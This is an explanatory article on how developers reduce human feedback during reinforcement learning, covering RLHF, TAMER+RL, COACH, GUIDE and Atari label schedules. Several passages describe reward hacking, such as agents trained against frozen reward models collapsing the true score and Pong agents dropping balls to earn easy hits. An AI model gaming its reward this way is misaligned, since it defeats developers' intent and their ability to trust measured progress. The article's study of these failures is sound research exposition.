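# Schedules for withdrawing human feedback as a model becomes more competent

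## What human feedback does in training, and how it can be withdrawn

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. This works well when a program can compute the reward, as with points in a video game. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a tidy kitchen, so for tasks like these developers ask people to judge the system's behaviour and build the reward from their judgements. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two papers from 2011. RLHF became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

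Human feedback, meaning any judgement by a person that enters training, is expensive. In *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course on the subject, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at one to ten dollars or more, and one from a language model at under a cent. Developers therefore use less human feedback as the system improves. A withdrawal schedule is a rule for how the amount, weight or role of human feedback shrinks over training. Some schedules are explicit, such as a formula for how many judgements to collect per hour, while others are in effect just the end date of a contract.

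### Demonstrations, ratings, comparisons and corrections

A person can teach a language model to summarise letters by writing a good summary herself (a demonstration), scoring the model's summary four out of five (a rating), picking the better of two of its summaries (a comparison), or editing its summary (a correction). *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally distinguishes these by what the person chooses from. A rater chooses a number within a fixed range for one given behaviour, and someone comparing chooses one of two behaviours. A corrector chooses a change to one given behaviour, and a demonstrator chooses from all possible behaviours.

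The more options an evaluator has, the more a single piece of feedback can convey and the more skill it takes to give. Comparisons take relatively little skill. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. But each comparison carries very little information, so developers need many of them.

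Ratings seem to carry more information, but their meaning can shift as the system improves, which matters for any schedule. With nothing to compare against, people tend to rate relative to what they have come to expect, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that this unspoken baseline is often the system's current behaviour. Four points for a clumsy early summary may therefore not mean the same as four points for a polished late one. A correction has a fixed point of reference because it always refers to something the system did. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that developers generally combine corrections with other kinds of feedback. In robotics, a person may also step in while the machine is still moving, which Kaufmann and colleagues call an intervention.

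### The RLHF loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in each situation or writes an answer to each prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop that most later work follows.

1. The policy produces outputs. A robot in simulation yields short video clips, a language model two or more answers to the same prompt.
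2. People compare the outputs in pairs. They may also be able to call a tie. Some forms let them say how strongly they prefer one answer, though developers usually reduce this to a plain choice before training on it.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a network that predicts these choices by giving every output a score. For text they typically take a language model and replace its last layer with one that puts out a single number.
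4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher.
5. The changed policy produces new outputs, and the loop starts again.

Language models first go through an extra stage, in which developers train the model on demonstrations so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, credits this standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Step 4 then also includes a penalty for moving away from that starting model. The algorithm maximises the average score minus τ times the policy's distance from the starting model, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

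In RLHF, people judge only a sample of what the policy does. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Having a person grade all of it would be too expensive, so a reward model does the grading. RLHF therefore delegates some of the judging to a model from the start, and a withdrawal schedule governs what happens to the judging that people still do.

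### From comparisons to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

To get from "A is better than B" to a score for each, developers nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers A to B when their scores are r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2 and summary B a score of 1. For this difference of 1, the formula gives 0.73, meaning that about 73 out of 100 people should pick A. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

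Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. If the person picks A, the choice the model rated more probable, the penalty is 0.31. If she picks B, it is 1.31, and the fit moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. People sometimes choose wrongly even when the gap between scores is wide, which the formula alone would make almost impossible, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a ten per cent chance that the person answers at random.

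Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparison data can determine only the differences between reward scores. Scores of 12 and 11 predict exactly the same choices as 2 and 1, so a reward of 12 has no meaning on its own. If a developer decides to stop collecting labels (single recorded judgements) once the reward passes some number, that threshold is arbitrary because the scale has no fixed zero.

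### What developers withdraw

The most obvious way to withdraw human feedback is to collect fewer labels. For example, people might judge a thousand pairs of outputs in the first week and a hundred in the tenth, while the rest of the training loop stays the same.

A developer can also keep the amount of human feedback the same but reduce its weight. If a robot learns from r + w·h, where r is a reward from its surroundings, h is a trainer's approval and w is a weight, then lowering w from 1 to 0 gradually removes the trainer's influence on learning, even if she gives feedback as often as before.

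Developers can also reduce the human share of the judging. They can give part of the work to an AI judge, which is a language model that scores or compares outputs (a method called AI feedback, or RLAIF), or to a program that computes a verifiable reward, for instance by checking a final answer. The human share can fall sharply even if the number of human labels stays the same. If people supply 10,000 judgements a month while the monthly total grows from 20,000 to a million, their share falls from half to one per cent.

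Finally, people can stop labelling outputs one by one and instead write the rules that an AI judge applies, or audit whatever has replaced them. An audit set is a batch of fresh human labels that developers keep out of training and use for this check. The number of labels is then a poor measure of human influence, because one sentence in the rules can affect every later judgement.

Developers have withdrawn human feedback further from some tasks than from others. According to the RLHF Book, model-written text has largely replaced human demonstrations. Academic studies find synthetic preference data about as good as human data, but the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, but people still have to write the tests and establish the correct answers.

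### What sets the pace

The simplest schedule reduces the rate of labelling based only on how long training has run. Christiano and colleagues, for example, halved the rate each time the number of steps doubled, a practice they called label annealing. Such a schedule is easy to plan and reproduce, but it keeps reducing the rate even if the policy has just taken up a new behaviour that nobody has judged yet.

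A label budget fixes the total number of labels but doesn't determine when they would help most. In industry, the budget often sets the pace of labeling. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and puts the price of a small one at about half a million dollars. Suppliers book their workers weeks or months ahead, so a team that would rather wait for its labels until the model has improved can't always do so.

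With a performance threshold, people withdraw their feedback once a measurement reaches a set level. The threshold might be a robot succeeding in nine out of ten attempts, or an AI judge agreeing with people on nine out of ten pairs. The first measures how well the robot does its task and the second how closely the judge matches human judgments, so the developer's choice between them matters a great deal.

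In principle, the most efficient rule is to ask for human feedback when the learner or the judge is uncertain. The Bradley–Terry formula partly explains why. For a given contrast between two outputs, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice. This product is 0.25 when both choices are equally likely and about 0.007 when the outputs' scores differ by 5, so labels add little when the choice is already predictable.

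But a pair of summaries can be a toss-up for two reasons. The summaries may be equally good, so people will split evenly no matter how many are asked, or the reward model may not have learned yet which is better. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that some popular measures pick up the first kind of uncertainty, when the aim is to find the second, which more labels would reduce. One way to find it is to train several reward models on different samples of the same labels and send people the pairs on which the models disagree. Christiano and colleagues did this and called it a crude approximation. Choosing pairs this way does not determine how quickly to withdraw feedback. It becomes a withdrawal schedule when the developer stops asking for labels wherever disagreement falls below a cutoff. Even then, models trained on samples of the same labels can agree and be wrong, especially about outputs unlike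 any that people have judged.

### Whose competence matters

The fact that a model now writes better summaries than most office staff doesn't mean people can stop grading it. The model's skill at the task is separate from the accuracy of the judge that would replace them, and from people's ability to judge the model.

Training moves the policy toward outputs that the substitute for human feedback scores highly, so whether the policy improves depends on the substitute's accuracy, not on the policy's current skill. A program that checks sums is reliable from the first day, so it can be used even while the policy gets nearly every sum wrong. An excellent translator trained against a judge that scores long sentences higher will produce longer and longer sentences. Growing skill can even make the judge's task harder, because once the gross mistakes are gone, the judge has to distinguish good answers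 from slightly better ones. It is also circular to treat a rising score from the substitute as evidence of the policy's skill, and then treat that skill as a reason to rely on the substitute.

General ability seems to be a precondition for a language model to judge outputs well. The RLHF Book reports that language models became dependable judges only with the generation of GPT-4. But general ability does not guarantee that a particular model judges a particular kind of output well, so this has to be measured separately.

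If outputs are too long or too technical for the people who grade them, the labels those people give become less reliable. This doesn't show that a replacement judge would be better, and it makes the replacement harder to check, because the usual test of a judge is how often it agrees with people.

The rate of agreement can also mislead because it doesn't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while data from AI judges has little noise but more bias. Two judges that are each wrong on ten pairs in a hundred can therefore affect training differently. If one errs at random, its mistakes largely cancel over many examples. If the other makes all ten mistakes in favour of the longer answer, the policy learns to write longer answers.

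### Distribution shift and reward hacking

A judge that is accurate at one point in training may also become less accurate later. One reason is distribution shift, the change in what the policy does during training, which makes old labels less informative about it. The reward model learned from outputs of an earlier policy, and the current policy produces some kinds of output that were rare or absent when people did the labelling. A reward model that predicts well on the old outputs can therefore predict poorly on the new ones. This can happen even if nobody made a mistake, because a policy can't improve without changing.

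Reward hacking means raising the measured reward through behaviour that the reward's designers did not want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it through a proxy gap, the true value of an output minus its score. Some stricter definitions require the true value to fall as the score rises. The general idea is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

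A judge that is accurate on average can still mislead training. Suppose ten answers are all worth exactly 5, and the judge scores them between 4 and 6, with errors that average out to zero. A policy that learns to produce the top-scoring answer will settle on the one the judge overrates by a full point. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning human labels set aside from the original collection, is not enough to show that a reward model is safe to train against. The reward model has to be reliable on the outputs that training will favor.

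Every source of reward has flaws. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model reduces many human values to one number, that an AI judge passes on its own blind spots, and that a program which checks final answers ignores how the policy reached them. The leash in step 4 of the loop limits how far the policy can go in exploiting these flaws, but doesn't remove them. New human labels on current outputs can expose them. A developer who freezes the reward model loses this check, because the reward model gets no new labels while the policy keeps training against it.

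## Fading out a trainer's approval: TAMER+RL

In TAMER (Teaching an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person trains an agent by watching it attempt a task and pressing one button to approve of what it has just done or another to disapprove. Several presses in a row count roughly as stronger approval or disapproval. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin introduced the method in the late 2000s for users who know the task but can't program.

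The agent treats the trainer's button presses as labels and fits a model, H(s, a), that predicts how much the trainer would approve of action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't look further ahead because the trainer's judgment already takes later consequences into account. In chess, for example, an ordinary reward is zero on every move until the game ends, but a trainer who sees a blunder can press the button within a second.

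Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the human signal as rich in information but flawed. The task's own reward carries less information, but they call it flawless because it defines which behaviour is best. People make mistakes, get bored and often expect too little of the agent. In earlier trials, agents that people trained by pressing buttons did well after a few attempts, but many agents that learned from the reward alone later overtook them. TAMER+RL aims to learn quickly from the trainer and then use the reward to reach a higher final performance.

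### Four ways to use the trainer's model

In the original version of TAMER+RL, the trainer finishes giving feedback before reinforcement learning begins, so H, the model of her feedback, no longer changes. The schedule therefore controls how much H influences the agent, not how many labels she gives.

Only the environment reward R defines success, and H is just a guide. The learning algorithm, SARSA(λ), keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compared four ways of bringing in H, each with a weight β:

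- Reward shaping adds the predicted approval to the reward that the agent learns from: R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β·H(s, a).
- Q augmentation adds it to the value estimate, both when the agent picks an action and when it updates the estimate: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β·H(s, a).
- Action biasing uses the same sum, Q(s, a) + β·H(s, a), but only to pick the action. The agent updates Q as if H did not exist.
- Control sharing lets H pick the action outright with probability min(β, 1). Otherwise the learning agent picks as usual.

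For every method except Q augmentation, β is multiplied by a fixed factor after each episode (one attempt at the task). In the 2010 experiments the factor was 0.98, so starting from 1, β would fall to about 0.36 after 50 episodes and 0.13 after 100. Under control sharing, H would determine the action on about 36 and 13 per cent of steps, respectively.

Under action biasing, suppose Q is −60 for going left and −61 for going right, while H is −1 for left and +1 for right. With β = 1, the sums are −61 and −60, so the agent goes right, as the trainer would want. With β = 0.36, they are −60.36 and −60.64, so it goes left. If Q stayed the same, the agent would switch to left once β fell below 0.5, after about 34 episodes. But Q does change, and if right is the better choice, the agent has had those 34 episodes to learn that.

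This schedule is purely a clock: after 100 episodes the weight is 0.13 whether the agent has mastered the task or is still failing.

### Mountain car and cart pole

In mountain car, a car at the bottom of a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb out. It loses a point for every time step it takes. Knox and Stone used models of two trainers from a group of 19 participants, the best one and one from the middle, and ran each method at least 40 times for 500 episodes. In cart pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a point for every step the pole stays up. Those runs lasted 150 episodes, and one of the authors trained H.

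To meet the paper's standard, a method had to earn more reward than both SARSA(λ) alone and an agent that simply followed H, both in total over the run and in the final episodes. Action biasing and control sharing met this standard on both tasks, but Q augmentation met it only on cart pole. Reward shaping helped on mountain car, but on cart pole its results did not differ significantly from those of SARSA(λ) alone, even with the best β.

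Those results use the best β found for each method. The best β for a new task isn't known in advance, so the authors also tested a wide range of values. They compared how badly each method did at its worst setting, how wide a range of values helped, and whether the same values worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

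Knox and Stone conclude that it is better for the trainer's approval to influence what the agent does than what it learns from the results. With reward shaping, the approval becomes part of Q, and the agent has to unlearn that part as β falls and the approval is withdrawn. Action biasing avoids this problem because Q is learned only from the environment reward.

The evidence for fading itself is weaker. In 2010 Knox and Stone tested eight methods on mountain car. Four beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, and three of these used a decaying weight, while none of the worst four did. But the methods also differed in other ways, and the later sensitivity tests varied β, not the decay factor of 0.98. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing the schedule, though the advice came from a trained teacher policy instead of a person. It compared five schedules and found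 that a linear decline ending halfway through training was more stable and easier to control than giving the teacher a budget of advice.

The benefit of the early guidance outlasted the guidance. A weight multiplied by 0.98 after each episode falls to about 0.0003 of its starting value by episode 400. Knox and Stone gave SARSA(λ) alone 1,000 episodes, and it still finished behind almost all the methods that had beaten it after 500.

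The guidance was much less effective if the initial Q-values were too high for every action. Trying an action could then only lower its estimate, so the actions the trainer recommended, which the agent tried most, soon looked worse than the ones it had never tried.

### Letting the trainer come back

A trainer may also want to step in midway through training, after the schedule has already reduced β, the weight on her feedback. For this case, Knox and Stone built a version in which the agent learns from her feedback and the environment's reward at the same time, and β depends on where she has recently given feedback.

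The agent describes each situation by a set of features, f, and keeps a number between 0 and 1, called a trace, for each of them. While the trainer is teaching, the traces of the active features rise: e_i becomes min(1, e_i + 0.2·f_i), so five steps with a feature fully active take its trace from 0 to 1. When she isn't teaching, all traces shrink by a constant factor at every step. The weight is then

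β = c · (e · f) / ‖f‖₁,

the average trace of the features active now, multiplied by a constant c. If c is 100 and the average trace is 0.9 in a part of the valley the trainer has just covered, β is 90 there. In a part she has hardly touched, with an average of 0.05, it is 5.

An author again did the training, in sessions of roughly 8 minutes for mountain car and 15 for cart pole. Each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, but both action biasing and control sharing did better than SARSA(λ) in every condition. Even the smallest advantage relative to the error bars was almost twice SARSA(λ)'s reward. Training from the first episode gave more reward over the whole run than training that began after 20 or 25 episodes. But over equal numbers of episodes from the start of teaching, the agents with prior experience did better in three of four comparisons and about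 equally well in the fourth, so the trainer could build on what the agent had already learned.

Recency still doesn't measure competence. Knox and Stone mention a 2011 method by Sridharan that increases β as Q and H agree more, so the trainer's influence grows as the agent's estimates move closer to hers. *Action Shaping* (2026) analyses something closer to a competence rule, in which the agent learns the strength of an offset added to its action choice. The first-order gain from a stronger offset vanishes as the underlying policy approaches the optimum, so there is less incentive to increase it as the policy improves.

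### Why the trainer can leave

TAMER+RL can fade out the trainer's influence because the environment reward remains. If she taught the car to waste ten steps, the agent still loses a point for each one and can discover this after her influence has gone. An agent trained only on a learned reward model has no environment reward to correct such a mistake.

A bonus that is never faded out can change what the agent should do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the classical condition that, to be harmless, a fixed bonus must be the discounted difference of a potential, a score attached to situations. The agent then loses on leaving a good situation whatever it gained by entering, so going in circles gains it nothing. Approval of individual actions generally doesn't meet this condition. An agent praised for every step towards a door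 might do best by stepping back and forth in front of it, and earlier researchers found such loops when they treated human feedback as a reward to maximise.

Fading removes the need for this condition. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method from 2022 in which the weight on the bonus falls linearly to zero before training ends, ideally early enough for an agent that has been exploiting the bonus to recover. Knox and Stone's weight gets close to zero but never reaches it. If future reward is discounted by γ per step, a bonus of at most b per step can change a policy's value by at most b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, β fixed at 0.13 and approval of up to 2, this limit is 26 points, enough to matter in mountain car. If β instead starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.98 after each episode, the limit is less than 0.01 after 500 episodes.

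The guarantee covers only the agent's final objective, not what it learns before then. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) proves that the shaped return equals the true return once the weight of its own fading bonus reaches zero, but notes that this doesn't undo earlier updates. An agent that has stopped exploring by then may keep bad habits it learned from the trainer.

There is less reason to fade out a person's feedback if their preference is part of the goal and not just a hint. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) reads approval from a person's brain activity and adds it to the reward. A weight of 0.7 on this signal gave the highest final returns, while 0.1 gave only slow improvement. The paper suggests starting with a low weight, so that the robot explores, and raising it later, but it tests only constant weights.

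### Trainers who praise less as the agent improves

In the examples so far, the designer withdraws the feedback, but trainers also do it themselves. Several early studies found that people gave less feedback as training went on, perhaps because they were satisfied or just tired.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge an action against what the learner usually does. They asked crowd workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, but the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, one group saw the dog walk straight through the forbidden squares, another saw it take a mediocre detour around them, and the rest saw it take the ideal route. In the third and last round, all the groups saw the same detour.

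People rated the first step of the last round on a scale from −50 to 50. Those who had seen the bad dog gave it an average of 9.8, those who had seen the mediocre one −18.3, and those who had seen the good one −10.8. Only the first group differed significantly from the others. So people praised or criticized the same step depending on what they had seen before. Fatigue can't explain this difference, because everyone had sat through the same number of rounds. The experiment doesn't rule out fatigue as a reason for the tapering in the earlier studies, since people here had to respond to every step.

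MacGlashan and colleagues model a trainer's feedback with the advantage function, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average value of the current policy's actions in state s. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one 5. If the agent picks the good action 20 per cent of the time, V is 6 and the good action's advantage is 4. At 90 per cent, V is 9.5 and the advantage is 0.5, and at 100 per cent the advantage is zero. A trainer who gives feedback like this withdraws it at the same pace as the agent becomes competent, so nobody has to set a schedule.

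Fading out approval works only if the learner interprets silence correctly. TAMER fits H, its model of the trainer's feedback, as if each reward measured the quality of the action, so weak praise can lower the estimate. In one demonstration, a small wheeled robot was taught to stay put near a ball with many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed, but after a single reward for staying, it drove off. If H had predicted 5 for staying and 3.5 for driving, and a single reward of 1 moved the first estimate halfway, staying would drop to 3 and driving would win. The demonstration used a weak reward rather than silence, but a learner that records silence as a reward of zero would lower the estimate further, to 2.5, so a trainer who stopped praising a good habit would be erasing it.

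MacGlashan and colleagues' alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback directly as the size of the change to the policy. Praise makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. In simulation, with feedback computed from the advantage function, COACH learned best, while 29 per cent of TAMER's runs failed to improve in 100 episodes. With feedback that judged each action by itself, TAMER was slightly better. On the robot, COACH learned all five behaviours tested, each in under two minutes, and TAMER learned three. But the trainer was a co-author who deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved, which favours COACH.

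### A simulator takes the trainer's place

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a system from Duke University and the US Army Research Laboratory, goes back to adding human feedback to the environment reward, but it replaces the trainer instead of gradually reducing her feedback. The trainer watches the agent and moves a mouse up and down a scale to rate it at every step. The agent learns from the sum of this rating and the environment reward. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and after ten minutes it takes over from the trainer.

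In TAMER+RL the trainer's influence shrinks towards zero. In GUIDE the trainer stops giving feedback, but the simulator's ratings keep their full weight so that the agent doesn't face a sudden change in reward. The simulator is then a frozen reward model whose ratings are added to the environment reward. The environment reward still steers the agent towards the task, but the policy that maximises the sum isn't guaranteed to be the best one for the task alone.

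Fifty people without special training took part, far more than in most earlier studies. The tasks were a bowling game, a search for treasure in a maze and a game of hide-and-seek. After ten minutes of human feedback and ten of simulated feedback, GUIDE's success rate in the maze games was up to 30 per cent higher than that of the same algorithm without a trainer. In bowling it made little difference. Zhang and colleagues assess the simulator only on its ratings of unseen attempts, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came after people stopped giving feedback.

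In *Pref-GUIDE*, their follow-up to GUIDE, Ji and Chen (2025) isolated that second phase by reusing the saved agents and ratings from GUIDE's 50 trainers and changing only what followed. They found that the same trainer often gave nearly identical behaviour very different ratings at different times, which they attribute to the trainers' rising expectations. Inattention could produce a similar scatter, but either way a network trained to reproduce the raw ratings gets contradictory labels.

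Ji and Chen therefore compared ratings only within windows of about five seconds, assuming that a person's standard hardly changes in that time. Ten ratings in a window give 45 pairs, and differences of less than 5 per cent of the scale count as ties. For each trainer, they fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to these pairs. With the 15 trainers who had scored highest on cognitive tests, agents then improved more than under GUIDE's simulator in all three games. With all 50 trainers, the agents did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt, because some people's ratings were too poor to learn from individually.

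Voting worked for everyone. All 50 reward models compared each pair, and the share of votes became the label for training a new model. Agents trained on the new model did best in every game, and in the two maze games they beat agents trained on a reward that experts had written by hand. Voting makes training more reliable after the trainer leaves, but it requires more than eight hours of human feedback for one maze game, with ten minutes from each of 50 people.

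## Asking for fewer comparisons over time: Atari games and simulated robots

In TAMER+RL, the trainer's feedback lost weight over time. Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, instead asked people fewer questions over time. Their agents received no environment reward, so they learned about a task only from people who compared pairs of video clips.

The researchers trained agents on eight control tasks for simulated robots, such as running, hopping and balancing a pole, and on seven Atari games. A program can compute the true reward in all of these, but the researchers hid it from the agents and used it only to measure results. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen. Contractors compared clips lasting one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per comparison. A run needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1 per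 cent of what the agent did.

### A falling label rate

Training began with comparisons between clips of an untrained policy acting at random. These comparisons made up a quarter of the labels for the robots (175 of 700) and 500 of the 5,500 labels for the Atari games. In the Atari runs, the researchers trained the reward model on this first batch before the policy started learning, because a policy trained with an untrained reward model may learn bad behaviors and never unlearn them.

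After that, the rate of labelling fell according to a formula:

- simulated robots: 2·10⁶ / (T + 2·10⁶)
- Atari games: 5·10⁶ / (T + 5·10⁶)

T is the number of time steps so far, and the result is the current rate as a fraction of the starting rate. The rate has halved when T equals the constant, which is 2 million steps for the robots and 5 million for the games. Doubling T roughly halves the rate only once T is much larger than the constant. Between 5 and 10 million steps, for example, the Atari rate falls only from 1/2 to 1/3.

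An Atari run lasted 50 million steps. If the rate falls smoothly, the number of labels collected by step T is proportional to ln(1 + T/5·10⁶). For the 5,000 labels that follow the first batch, this gives:

| Steps so far | Rate relative to the start | Labels collected | Share of the 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1/2 | 1,450 | 29% |
| 10 million | 1/3 | 2,290 | 46% |
| 25 million | 1/6 | 3,740 | 75% |
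| 45 million | 1/10 | 4,800 | 96% |
| 50 million | 1/11 | 5,000 | 100% |

The first tenth of training therefore gets about 29 per cent of these labels and the last tenth about 4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent each at a constant rate. The actual figures differed somewhat because the researchers lowered the rate in steps and the contractors worked at uneven speeds.

The schedule only determines when to collect a fixed total of labels, so it doesn't save any by itself. Christiano and colleagues chose a falling rate to balance having a good reward model from the start against adapting it as the policy improves and reaches new situations. The reward model has to be good early because the policy learns from it at every step. Early labels are also useful for longer, but they describe behaviour further from what the policy does later.

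For the Atari games, they also trained the reward model only on a buffer of the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would still have enough influence once the total had grown large. Under the smooth version of the schedule, the last label from the random policy drops out of this buffer at around step 16 million. After that the buffer changes slowly, because few labels are coming in. At the end of the run, half of its labels date from before step 22 million, and the last tenth of training has replaced only about 200 of the 3,000.

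With 700 labels, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were mixed. Many runs were repeated with a simulated judge, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. With 3,300 simulated labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never matched it on Breakout and Space Invaders. Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer simulated labels. The method also worked for goals without a ready-made reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

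The researchers didn't compare the falling rate with a constant one, so none of this shows that lowering the rate helped. The evidence that timing matters at all is weak. They suspect human labels did worse partly because contractors labelled in bursts, so many labels covered the same narrow range of behaviour. One contractor departed from the usual schedule while labelling the hopping robot, and the researchers blame this for the robot's irregular progress.

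### All the labels at the start

The researchers tested the most extreme form of early labelling by collecting all the simulated labels at the beginning of training, then letting the policy train against the resulting reward model. These agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

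Christiano and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. The early reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximises only that part can behave bizarrely. In Pong, for example, a player who moves at random misses most balls and rarely beats the opponent, so the early clips probably contain many conceded points and very few scored ones. A reward model trained on those clips can learn that missing the ball is bad without learning that scoring is good, and then rate an endless rally as perfect play.

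The paper concludes that human feedback has to be interleaved with the policy's learning. But in this experiment, the labels stopped before the policy could do anything. The result is strong evidence against withdrawing feedback from a beginner, but little evidence about withdrawing it from a competent agent.

### Fewer labels in total

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used the same falling rate on nine games and varied the total number of labels. Their full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over 50 million steps, which is about nine hours of work at the 750 comparisons an hour they assumed. The reduced schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. The first batch shrank in the same proportion as the rest, so these experiments changed how many questions the judge answered but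 not when.

In most runs the agent could also learn from a few games played by an expert. It began by imitating them and then improved using the reward model. The judge was usually simulated.

The effect of using fewer labels depended on the game. Without demonstrations, halving the labels from 6,800 to 3,400 cut the score in Breakout from about 100 to 40, left Pong at 19, and raised Q*bert from 5,800 to 7,800. Results varied between runs, so the apparent gain in Q*bert is not evidence that fewer labels are better. With demonstrations, more labels helped in Q*bert and in three games that are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

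Demonstrations could also replace many comparisons. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest label budget beat one with the full budget but no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

They also tried withdrawing the demonstrations by gradually phasing out the part of the training objective that rewards imitation. This improved the agent in Enduro, a racing game in which the expert had played rather badly. With the same schedule, the agent's performance in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye dropped as the imitation term faded.

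Simulated judges may make small label budgets look safer than they are. In Pong, the agent needed very few simulated labels, but it improved significantly when given more human labels. The human judges mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of pairs, and their preferences sometimes differed from the score. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over winning points, so the agent could gain by dropping a ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

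### Frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues then tested their reward models on their own. For each game, they took the reward model from the most successful run with the full schedule, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. One might expect the new agent to have an advantage, because it had the finished reward model from its first step, while the original agent had to learn from one that was still being trained.

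The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the reward predicted by the frozen model rose dramatically while the true score collapsed. This was a clear case of reward hacking, in which the agents found behaviour to which the model assigned too much reward and produced it more and more.

The simulated judge never mislabels a pair, so a more likely cause is that the reward models were accurate over long stretches of play but imprecise about exactly when the agent earned a reward. Suppose picking up a key earns points, and most clips that show the pickup also show the approach. The model may then give some reward for the approach, which an agent can collect repeatedly by walking up to the key and away again. Ibarz and colleagues note that imprecisely timed rewards made the models exploitable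 in some games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are also so rare that many pairs had none in either clip, and such pairs give the reward model little information about what is worth doing.

The first agents had the same kind of reward model but did not end up this way. While labels are still coming in, an exploit that becomes common in the agent's play also becomes common in the clips, and the judge marks it down. In some online runs, especially those with noisy labels, the researchers saw the true score drop while the predicted reward rose, but these drops were temporary. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback.

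A small number of labels prevented it. The full schedule starts at about 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps and falls to about five by the last tenth of the run. The judge saw randomly chosen clips, with no special effort to look for exploits. In these games, going from no new labels to a few seems to make a large difference, and going from a few to many a much smaller one.

But the experiment doesn't reproduce a developer stopping labelling late in a run. The new agents began untrained and took 50 million steps against a frozen reward model. They could pass through situations that the original agent never visited, or visited only while an earlier version of the reward model was in use. A competent agent whose labels stop at step 45 million already behaves much like the agent in the recent clips, and it has less training left in which to find an exploit. It might therefore be safer, though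 we can't estimate how much safer from the frozen runs.

### Stopping the labels partway through a run

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) comes closer to that situation. In its experiments, a judge compares whole attempts at a task while the agent learns. After a set number of attempts, the judge stops giving labels, and the same agent continues training with the reward model frozen.

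Their reward model is a decision tree instead of a neural network. It sorts each moment by a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether a spacecraft is below a certain height, and gives every moment in the same group the same reward. A person can read the tree and see what the agent is rewarded for.

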